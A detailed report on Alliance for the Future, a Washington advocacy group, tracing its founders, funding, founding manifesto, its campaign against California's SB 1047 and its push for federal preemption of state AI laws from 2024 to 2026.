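# Alliance for the Future: Its Campaigns Against AI-Risk Regulation, 2024 to 2026

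## The founders, the money and the founding argument

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) is a nonprofit advocacy group in Washington, D.C., that opposes artificial intelligence rules meant to prevent catastrophes, such as mass-casualty attacks or a loss of human control over machines. The group launched in early 2024 with Brian Chau as executive director and the computer scientist Perry Metzger as chairman of the board. Within months it was campaigning against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. It later campaigned for a national law to override the states' AI rules.

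### The debate in early 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known proponent of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that governments should agree internationally to ban large training runs. Politicians in Washington took notice, and the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy* lists the steps that followed: regulatory principles from Senator Josh Hawley in June 2023, a wide-ranging executive order from President Biden in October, nine Senate forums on AI, and a House bill in March 2024.

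People who hold these fears have no agreed name for themselves. Their opponents call them "doomers", which many of them find somewhat offensive, according to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. AFTF calls them "techno-nihilists" instead in its founding manifesto.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants faster technological progress, above all in AI, and rejects most limits on it. It grew up on Twitter from 2022. Tech Policy Press' *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* credits the name to Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer who posted as "Beff Jezos". Verdon meant it mainly as a rebuttal to the fear of human-level AI among effective altruists, a philanthropic movement that pays for much of the research on AI risk. E/acc soon drew technologists who did not work on AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* attributes this to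 their wider worry that public distrust of the technology industry had grown strong enough to stifle it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put similar ideas into his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 and named the Jezos account a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, according to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

Verdon sits on AFTF's board, and the press saw the group as an arm of his movement, e/acc. Chau resisted the label. In an interview a week after the launch, he said that e/acc had positions on the meaning of life, whereas AFTF was a practical organisation with a much narrower scope. He added that he had no ill will toward the movement.

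### Metzger and the Extropians

Metzger came to these questions three decades earlier through the Extropians, a libertarian circle that hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. According to *The Subculture*, Max More and Tom Morrow founded the group's formal organization, the Extropy Institute, in 1990. The institute ran conferences, a newsletter and an email list. The Observer (1995) described the members as programmers, researchers, philosophy graduates and libertarians who opposed "all that doomy stuff about finite resources".

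Metzger founded the email list. Fehlinger (2001), in *Diminishing degrees of separation*, reported learning this from the list's archive after friends had mentioned Metzger to him. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, confirmed it the same day and gave the year as 1991. More recalled that Metzger had once been "an incredibly prolific poster" and then stopped abruptly; Fehlinger had found only one later message, from 1997. Metzger has also owned a well-known mailing list on cryptography, and CryptoCoinsNews quotes his description of himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist". His hostility to AI licensing fits a general objection to government that he held long before there was an AI industry to defend, so it is not a recent adaptation to the industry's needs.

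Yudkowsky was on the same list, as was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose work later did much to make AI risk a respectable subject. Some of the people Metzger has been arguing with were therefore once on the list with him. *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode, traces the fear of superintelligence back to these optimists.

He has publicly argued that AI will bring immense benefits and that apocalyptic warnings about it are misplaced. He has made this case on podcasts, and he writes a newsletter called *Diminished Capacity*. He also runs an AI start-up that has not yet shown its product, so he has a commercial as well as a philosophical interest in how AI is regulated.

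### Who founded it and who runs it

Alliance for the Future most probably launched in March 2024. The manifesto quotes press reports on the scandal over political bias in Google's Gemini model, which broke in late February, and a reader commenting below it refers to an upcoming visit to Washington in April.

It is less clear who founded the group. *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an episode of the podcast The Dynamist, introduces its guest Metzger as "founder of Alliance for the Future". It is dated 1 August 2023, some seven months before the launch, so either the project already had its name or somebody revised the description afterwards. The AI-policy publication Transformer called Chau "founder and director" in 2024. The staff list on Alliance for the Future's *About Us* page gives nobody the title of founder. A later podcast biography calls Metzger "co-founder and chairman", which best fits the evidence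 if he and Chau founded the group together, with Metzger chairing the board and Chau running the office.

The third board member, alongside Metzger and Verdon, is Jon Askonas, who teaches politics at Catholic University of America and is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He appeared with Metzger on that 2023 podcast. Verdon now heads Extropic, a start-up that makes AI hardware. Alliance for the Future also lists two people who are not on the board. Van Lindberg, its "Distinguished Scholar", is an intellectual-property lawyer who specialises in software. Neil Siefring, its senior fellow, is a former senior staffer in the House of Representatives with more than twenty years' experience in policy and communications.

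The same page lists Chau under "Alumni" as former executive director. The entry gives no date or reason for his departure, and no announcement of it has been found. The page lists no successor.

While Chau still ran the group, Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* quoted his posts on race and women. Chau had repeatedly called the United States a "Black Supremacist country". He had written that "George Floyd was a deepfake" and that Floyd was a domestic abuser, the latter a claim Transformer called false. Other posts described single women as "leftover" and many young women as "undateable". Chau did not respond to Transformer's request for comment. Nothing on record connects the article with his departure.

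### The money

AFTF is a 501(c)(4), the US tax category for "social welfare" nonprofits. It may lobby as its main activity, which an ordinary charity may not, but its donors generally get no tax deduction. It must file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which the public can ask to see. The public copy of a full return, Form 990, shows total income, spending and officers' pay, but not donors' names. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) groups have not had to give those names to the IRS either. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) uses the common term "dark money" for Build American AI, another AI advocacy nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

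No Form 990 from AFTF for 2024 or 2025 has surfaced, nor has any donor's statement or reported budget. Alliance For The Future Of Israel, a charity with its own page at ProPublica, is a different organisation. The missing records are weak evidence of anything. A group that normally takes in no more than $50,000 a year may file a short electronic notice with no accounts in it, so a very small AFTF could have met every filing requirement and still left almost no public record of its finances. Larger sums should appear in the tax authorities' files, and payments to lobbyists may appear in the federal lobbying register.

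The identity of the funders therefore remains unknown. The founding manifesto includes an appeal for donations, but nobody has reported how many people gave or how much. It quotes Andreessen and another investor, Peter Thiel, with approval, but that is not evidence that either of them gave money. Two of the three board members run companies that stand to gain from light regulation, which also does not establish who funds the group. The manifesto accurately describes the other side as "well-funded". Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI and biosecurity researchers at Washington's think tanks. AFTF has given no comparable figure for itself.

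### The manifesto

Chau probably wrote the manifesto that announced Alliance for the Future, since it slips once into the first person singular and readers thanked him for it in the comments. The manifesto argues against AI regulation by defining artificial intelligence as "a process, not an object", a family of statistical methods that ranges from programs one engineer could write in a night to models that cost a billion dollars. It says that nearly every company will use such methods within decades. An agency that licensed AI would then have to supervise the software and formulas of the whole economy, much as if it were licensing statistics, which the manifesto calls completely infeasible.

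The point is a good objection to a law covering "AI" in general. It is a much weaker objection to the proposals that most alarmed AFTF, because those concerned only the far end of the range. The 2023 letter asked for a pause only on systems beyond GPT-4, which excluded the one-night program, and SB 1047 set a cost threshold. Chau gave a better version of the worry in his interview, where he said that lawmakers picture ChatGPT when they write a rule, and the rule ends up applying to mundane uses in logistics or data analysis that they never had in mind. But a narrow enough law would avoid that problem, so this is an argument for careful drafting.

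The manifesto then argues that the law should punish people who misuse AI. If somebody writes a C++ program to defraud people, the courts punish the fraudster and leave the language's inventors and other users alone, and the same applies to email scams. The manifesto claims that governments have always dealt with new technology by "banning the negative action, not the technology itself", and it lists fraud, identity theft and child pornography as the misuses to worry about.

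The manifesto's historical examples are weaker than its principle. Its examples of technologies Americans are comfortable with include cars and aeroplanes, but American law imposes safety rules on both before any accident happens. Drivers need licences, cars must meet safety standards, and the government certifies an airliner's design before it carries passengers. The manifesto also wrongly states that the United States has banned nuclear energy. Regulation has made new reactors slow and costly to build, but nuclear plants still supply close to a fifth of the country's electricity.

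The manifesto then argues that established companies use licences and new agencies to shut out younger rivals. Many people in Washington shared this suspicion. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported fears that the technology fortunes behind effective altruism were promoting safety rules to protect the leading AI firms. The economist Robin Hanson, another veteran of the Extropians' list, gave Politico a less sinister explanation. He said many effective altruists sincerely think "fewer players who are more carefully watched" would be safer. The result is the same for a start-up that cannot afford the licence. But a rule can favour established companies without being a plot by them, and not all of them wanted licensing. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes months of conversations between IBM and Representative Jay Obernolte, chair of the House AI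 Task Force, who by April 2024 was calling licences for the most advanced models "the wrong path".

AFTF's remedy for concentration is open source, by which it mostly means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Training a large model such as Meta's Llama 2 can cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware alone. Once somebody has paid for the training, others can adapt the model without paying again, engineers without rich backers can enter the field, and outsiders can find and fix security flaws. The manifesto adds a political benefit, which is that many models would reflect many points of view instead of a handful of companies imposing their own. Chau told his interviewer that he would strongly oppose anything that stopped people from publishing open weights, which he said the First Amendment probably protected.

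Open weights make the rule about punishing the act harder to apply, because it depends on catching the culprit. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records and cut a user off, but once the weights are public it can do neither, and it cannot recall the copies.

The deeper objection is that punishment comes too late when the harm is too large to repair. Suppose a company takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of doing a trillion dollars in damage. The expected harm is a billion dollars. If the company has only ten billion to lose, its own expected loss is ten million, a hundredth of the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit will make it about as careful as a ten-million-dollar risk warrants. An attacker who intends to die has even less to fear from a court.

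The objection also does not depend on machines that rebel. Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger lies in the raw power that superintelligent AI would confer and in lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. The harm may also be accidental. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, opens with Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. Nobody intended this, so a law against the harmful act would not have deterred anyone.

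AFTF's manifesto doesn't address a catastrophe of this kind. Its nearest answer is that restrictions are also hard to reverse: once a crackdown begins, "like with nuclear energy", undoing it is much harder. It adds that policies against dual-use models would lead to American deaths by weakening the country's defence. Chau said it was not worth harming the great majority of innocent users to get at a few bad actors, but he would support, or at least not oppose, a law that hit the bad actors and barely affected anyone else. Weighing the harms this way is reasonable, and the result depends almost entirely on how likely the worst harms are and how bad they would be. The manifesto assumes that Metzger is right that the warnings are misplaced. If he is, the existing law on fraud and theft may well be enough.

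## The campaign against California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047 was the first specific bill AFTF fought. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Its three sponsors were the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

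### What the bill required

The bill applied only to the largest models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the official analysis for a hearing on 18 June, defines a "covered model" as one trained with both more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and more than $100 million worth of computing power. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so the bill covered nothing yet on the market. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became responsible for it.

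The developer had to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity counted too, but harm from information that the public could already find elsewhere did not.

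The bill required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that named the tests it would run. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. It would then have to certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury. In the June text, those certificates would go to a new Frontier Model Division within the state government. The Attorney General would enforce the law and could seek damages, court orders and civil penalties of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones.

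Legislators rewrote much of this in August. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the changes. The amendments removed the criminal penalties for perjury, and a duty of "reasonable care" replaced the stricter "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause catastrophe. They eliminated the Division and gave its oversight role to the Attorney General, but kept a nine-member board. They also set a separate cost threshold of $10 million for fine-tuning. According to KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. The Assembly passed the amended bill 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9.

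### What AFTF did

AFTF began its campaign with a call to action, issued when the bill would still have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. According to Transformer, the group warned that the Division would be "unaccountable" and have "police powers". AFTF claimed that the Division could imprison model developers for the "thoughtcrime" of AI research. Chau also said that the bill had been "fast tracked".

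Chau also warned of the bill's unintended consequences for the whole country in *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, an article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. After the August amendments, he wrote *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* for his newsletter, From the New World. In September he signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto, and added a one-line message supporting open research and open distribution of software. The letter has 228 signatures, including a few duplicates. Verdon signed too, as head of Extropic, and told the governor that regulatory ambiguity would paralyse small start-ups.

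Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. AFTF issued a statement, and the newsletter From the New World quoted its line about the chance to "put aside partisan politics to grow the pie for everyone". The same issue contained Chau's fullest argument against the bill's liability rules.

The legislature's records show little sign of AFTF. The June analysis lists nineteen registered opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet, but not AFTF, and no testimony from the group has surfaced. The list also omits Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that fought the bill hardest in public, and ALEC Action (2024), a conservative group that had sent the legislature a letter of opposition with eight other organisations four days before the hearing. AFTF's absence therefore shows only that it had no registered position at that hearing. It does not settle whether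 the group lobbied in Sacramento, because the Secretary of State keeps California's register of paid lobbyists separately.

*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, lists AFTF among the industry groups against the bill and Metzger among the individual experts against it. It also quotes Askonas, identified by his think-tank title, on the "indefinite liability" that open-source developers would assume.

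### Police powers, prison and the fast track

The claim about police powers was false. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of the spring version, describes the Division as reviewing developers' certificates and giving advice. By June, the bill also had the Division accrediting auditors, publishing anonymised safety reports, charging fees and, from 2027, adjusting the computing thresholds. Adjusting the thresholds would let officials decide which companies the law covered. But the Division could not arrest or search anyone, and only the Attorney General could take a developer to court.

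"Unaccountable" is easier to defend as a description of the spring text, which placed the Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The June amendments put the Division under a five-member board. The governor would choose three members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other two.

The claim about jail had some basis. The bill required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, which, as Chamber of Progress pointed out, carries up to four years in prison in California. In the spring version, a developer could also avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying before training that a model would not have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. Opponents reasonably asked how anyone could swear to the abilities of a model that did not yet exist.

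Perjury means stating something one knows to be false. A researcher did not commit it by training a dangerous model, nor did an executive by making an honest mistake about one. The spring text also contained a provision for good-faith errors. The people at risk of prison were senior officers who lied to the state in writing, so Transformer was right to call the phrase "Jail for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research" false. Wiener's claim that the bill did not threaten prison at all was too strong while the perjury clause remained.

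Wiener also slightly understated the bill's reach in a public letter, which *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported in July. He insisted that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then followed, but the June text also allowed action on an imminent threat to public safety.

Wiener also rejected the "fast tracked" claim, and the bill's timeline supports him. The bill took almost seven months to get from introduction to final passage, and legislators amended it repeatedly as it went through committees in both houses. It did move easily, with a single vote against it in the Senate, and Goldman wrote that it had "moved swiftly", but its popularity with legislators does not mean that they took procedural shortcuts.

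Chau's August post is the closest AFTF came to correcting itself. He wrote that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways", especially on criminal liability, though he still said the earlier version arrested researchers for publishing models. He said the new version "only fines them enough to bankrupt any individual or small company". Under the June formula, the maximum first penalty for a model that cost $100 million would have been $10 million. An individual or small company was unlikely to have trained such a model, although damages after a real catastrophe could have ruined a large company.

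Chau said legislators had merely renamed the Division the Board of Frontier Models. This was wrong, because the June text already contained both, with the Division under the Board. In August legislators removed the Division and enlarged the Board. Chau also argued that Wiener had held the changes back until August to control the story, but the June analysis records that Wiener had publicly committed to reworking the enforcement provisions with the next committee. Wiener told KQED that he made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom during a budget deficit.

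### Who pays when a stranger modifies the model

AFTF's most substantial objection was to derivative liability, a developer's legal responsibility for harm done with versions of its model that other people have modified.

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing power to train a covered model and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them, spends $50,000 on fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals, and uses the result to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. The attack is a critical harm because the damage exceeds $500 million. The stranger spent far less than the $10 million at which responsibility could pass to whoever did the fine-tuning, so the modified copy still counts as a derivative of the company's model, and the company's duties extend to it.

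To hold the company liable, the Attorney General would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care. For example, the company could have never tested how easily fine-tuning removed its safeguards, or it could have published the model despite knowing that this was easy and what the model could then do. If it had tested for this, followed a sound protocol and reasonably concluded that the model would give an attacker little help, it would have a good defence. It would not be at fault for failing to switch off the stranger's copy, because the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. If the stranger had spent $12 million on fine-tuning and also passed the computing threshold, the stranger would have become the responsible developer.

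Chau compared the rule to punishing a car manufacturer when "someone mounts a machine gun on their car" and shoots people with it. He wanted the law to punish the person who commits the crime, as AFTF's manifesto had argued for technology in general. The comparison works if the modification creates the danger. In Chau's own example, someone adds classified data that the original model lacked, and it would be hard to blame the developer for that.

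The comparison works badly for the attack on the grid, because the model already had the dangerous skill when the company released it and the stranger only removed the restraint. A closer comparison is a manufacturer that sells the car with the gun already fitted and a trigger lock that any owner can remove in minutes. American courts sometimes hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they should have foreseen. Whether any AI model resembles the armed car is a factual question, and in June 2024 the committee's analysts thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

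Chau also argued that new rules were unnecessary because companies were already liable for unsafe products. That argument is hard to reconcile with his claim that the bill was a radical break. The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, which is the ordinary standard of negligence law. If they already owed the public that care, the bill changed less than he said, and its main additions were the written protocols, the audits and a public official with the power to sue.

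The better argument for AFTF's side comes from the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill. Its analysts cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, for GPT-4's training. They also cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one part in 65 million of the training figure. Yet the June bill made the original developer responsible for any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the computing power of the original training, and the analysts wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". A company that publishes its weights cannot test every modification in that range. If a court decided that reasonable care required such testing, the only safe course would be to keep the weights private. AFTF had good reason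 to worry about this, and the August change to "reasonable care" reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom's reasons only partly overlapped with AFTF's. He called the bill "well-intentioned", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), but objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He said it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. AFTF also wanted rules about uses instead of models, and would have welcomed his demand for a policy based on "empirical evidence and science", which Chau quoted in his newsletter.

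The rest of Newsom's message went against AFTF's position. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that developers must adopt safety protocols, a passage that the Assembly committee quoted a year later in its analysis of the successor bill. He accepted that a state might have to act without Congress. He also objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. AFTF never argued that the bill covered too few models. Newsom did not cite AFTF's main concerns, derivative liability and open weights, among his reasons.

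The bill's supporters thought Governor Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing it were not his real ones. The blog Astral Codex Ten collected the views of anonymous people on the losing side. They pointed first to Ron Conway, a technology investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, and then to the investors Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan. They described Andreessen Horowitz as loud but "maybe not the one with the most political clout". AFTF is not among the people and firms they blamed. These sources were guessing at Newsom's motives, but they had good reason to notice which opponents were effective.

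Other supporters also blamed companies. Aguirre (2024), in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, described "furious lobbying" by the AI developers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* attributed the veto to industry pressure.

The better-known opponents left evidence of their part in the debate that AFTF did not. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, Tan's start-up incubator, each organised an open letter with hundreds of start-ups, and Wiener answered them publicly. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the legislature on behalf of a coalition of trade associations. The Assembly committee quoted its complaint that developers had to certify a model before training it, and then removed the exemption that caused the problem. The committee also quoted the Chamber's view that liability should rest with users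 who intend harm, which is AFTF's central principle almost word for word.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", criticized the bill in *Fortune*. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li in a statement opposing it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the thin evidence of catastrophic risk and to liability for downstream use, and Chau quoted her at length. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress asked Newsom in August to veto the bill. When he vetoed it, he turned to Li to lead the work on new guardrails. Fellow California Democrats gave him political cover that AFTF, whose director wrote about "Doomer billionaires", could not have provided.

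Newsom would very probably have vetoed the bill without AFTF, because he would have heard the same case from people he had much more reason to listen to. The group's arguments were already widespread. Another signatory of the open letter made the point about car manufacturers and criminals before Chau published his version, and Chamber of Progress had quoted a similar line about a Ford Mustang and a bank robbery. Somebody in the governor's office may still have read Chau's articles, and AFTF's appeal may have produced letters and calls that nobody counted. The veto was enough to kill the bill, since the Assembly's 49 votes were five short of the two-thirds needed to override it.

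### SB 53

Newsom convened a working group, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote its main recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. The September 2025 analysis *SB 53*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a much narrower law than SB 1047. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The maximum penalty is $1 million. Newsom signed the bill that month.

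SB 53 omits the provisions that AFTF had attacked most fiercely. It doesn't create a Frontier Model Division, require a certificate under penalty of perjury, or hold developers responsible for a catastrophe that someone else causes with a modified copy of their model. But it is based on the premise, which AFTF rejected in 2024, that the state should regulate the largest models because they might cause a catastrophe.

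Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the new bill, SB 53, outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further. The committee's summary does not mention AFTF as a supporter or opponent, and there is no known statement by the group on the bill.

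## Washington: from opposing federal rules to overriding state laws

AFTF's federal work began with its reply to a March 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. The report recommended audits, disclosures and other ways of holding AI developers accountable at every stage, from the collection of training data to the finished product. AFTF objected in a statement that Chau also ran in his newsletter, From the New World, as *Contra Kitchen Sink AI Regulation*. AFTF argued that almost all the harms on the NTIA's list arise at the two ends of that process, with privacy and copyright problems coming from the training data and most of the rest from products in use. It concluded that rules for the companies in between, which fine-tune someone else's model or build tools around it, would burden start-ups and prevent little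 harm.

This is a sensible way to test a regulation, but Chau overstated the result. He wrote that NTIA had not offered "a single argument" for intervening in the middle stages, even though he quoted the argument in its report that fine-tuning can make a model's dangers worse. He also conceded that "obstacles to reliable control by humans" might not fit his scheme, but he said no more about them, although they were the harm on the list closest to the fears AFTF existed to oppose.

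AFTF then backed a federal law that would override some state laws. *Research-Level Pre-Emption for Artificial Intelligence Models* supports a "BALANCE AI Act", under which only the federal government would regulate the development of models, while states could still regulate their misuse. Under such a law, California could have prosecuted someone who used a model to attack a power grid, but it could not have enacted SB 1047. The act would also treat whatever people made with AI as their own speech. The brief's summary names no sponsor in Congress. The brief is undated, but it probably appeared after September 2024, because AFTF appears to list its papers from newest to oldest and puts this one above an item on the SB 1047 veto.

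On 14 March 2025 AFTF answered the White House's call for advice on a national AI Action Plan. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) proposed "targeted" preemption of the most disruptive state laws, such as AI licensing or liability regimes, while leaving states free to address narrower local concerns. If preemption failed, AFTF suggested, Washington could use conditions on federal grants to nudge states towards lighter rules. AFTF also wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to support open-weight models. It urged the government to stay out of AI treaties and to avoid export controls that would push friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers.

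### The ten-year pause

Two months later, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. In *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI*, AFTF praised the committee that approved the moratorium. On 28 May, after the House had passed the bill, Metzger wrote to the Senate's leaders asking them to include the provision in their version.

The House text, as quoted by Lawfare, would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted laws that eased the use of AI, general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, and provisions that carried criminal penalties. If a bank used AI to screen loan applicants, for example, a state could still have sued the bank under its general law against lending discrimination, but it could not have enforced a special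 rule requiring the bank to test the software for bias.

In the letter to senators that Alliance for the Future (2025) published, Metzger wrote that the pause "temporarily prevents new AI-specific state laws from taking effect". This understated the pause's reach, because a ban on enforcement also suspends laws already in force, such as New York City's requirement since 2023 that employers audit automated hiring tools for bias. Metzger was right that technology-neutral laws would have stayed in effect.

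Supporters of the pause had a legitimate concern. A company might train a model in Ohio and sell it in Arizona, and another developer might refine it in Massachusetts. If each state requires different tests, the companies must satisfy all three, and the strictest large state in effect sets policy for people who cannot vote there. Compliance also burdens small firms most, because much of the legal work costs about the same whatever a company's size. Metzger's letter mentioned more than a thousand pending state bills, but that figure exaggerates the patchwork because most bills never become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that favours preemption, counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

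The pause would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with a federal one. AFTF said this would give Congress time to write one, but it could as easily have removed the pressure to do so, because companies that preferred no rules would have had ten years to block them. GPT-4 was then only two years old, and nobody knew what models would be able to do by 2035. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress rarely preempts a whole policy area and has often moved quickly when states went too far. That history is a reason to prefer something like AFTF's March request, for preemption of particular kinds of state law, over the blanket provision it endorsed in May.

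On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill. Republicans were using a special budget procedure that let them pass the bill with a simple majority but required each provision to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz had tied the pause to broadband grants. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the measure, blames its failure on this workaround and on vague drafting that widened its reach. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise had collapsed.

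Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called the vote "a serious loss" for American innovation. It argues that nobody would want each state to set its own standards for aviation safety or nuclear research. Those are good examples of national regulation, but they are awkward ones for an opponent of licensing, as were the aeroplanes and nuclear plants in the manifesto.

### From the Action Plan to a federal floor

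President Trump's Action Plan, released three weeks after the Senate vote, matched two of AFTF's requests. It encouraged open-weight models and directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI funding. It also called for two things AFTF had not requested, government evaluation of advanced models for national-security risks and more research on how to control them. The White House had received more than 10,000 comments, so the overlap is weak evidence that it acted on AFTF's.

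On 23 October AFTF replied to another White House request, this time about regulations that held AI back. The comment, from Alliance for the Future (2025), names the lack of a national framework as the "single greatest barrier" and asks officials to work with Congress on preemption. Its other five requests were:

- more federal data for training AI, with simpler sharing between agencies
- faster government purchasing, and technical standards that avoid "speculative" risk frameworks
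- a single federal guide to replace overlapping guidance from agencies
- revision of older rules that unintentionally block AI in fields such as health and energy
- quicker permits for data centres

Republicans tried again in November to pass preemption, in what *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) described as a last-minute effort to insert it into the annual defence bill. Five days after that effort began, 36 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing a ban on state AI laws, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill without preemption.

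Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. In March, AFTF had suggested using grants this way. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

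AFTF kept pressing for a federal statute. Its senior fellow, Neil Siefring, was one of 43 signatories of a coalition letter dated 28 January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The signatories asked Congress for a targeted, temporary override but did not say how long it should last. On 20 March the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Four days later Siefring signed a second coalition letter, published by Independent Women (2026), urging Congress to adopt the framework. This is AFTF's latest known public action.

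Congress has since moved away from what AFTF wanted. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, labour and civil society groups all opposed it. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, covering developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would have barred states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

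On 19 November Trahan's office announced that the bill would instead set a "floor", Broadband Breakfast reported. States may exceed a federal floor, so if the bill required developers to report serious incidents within a month, California could insist on two weeks. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which was AFTF's main complaint. The full text of the new version is not yet public. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over Congress in January. Lawfare's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue, but says a federal standard is possible. No federal statute currently overrides state AI laws.

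AFTF's vocabulary changed over these two years. The group still describes itself as a coalition against "the escalating panic around AI", and its March 2025 comment complained of "fear-mongers". Metzger's letter two months later referred to consistency, clarity and consumer protection. By early 2026 AFTF was writing in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that "the question is not whether AI should be governed" but how. The March 2026 coalition letter still used the older language, blaming a "fear-based narrative pushed by activists" for state legislation. AFTF signed that letter with 31 others and may not have written any of it.

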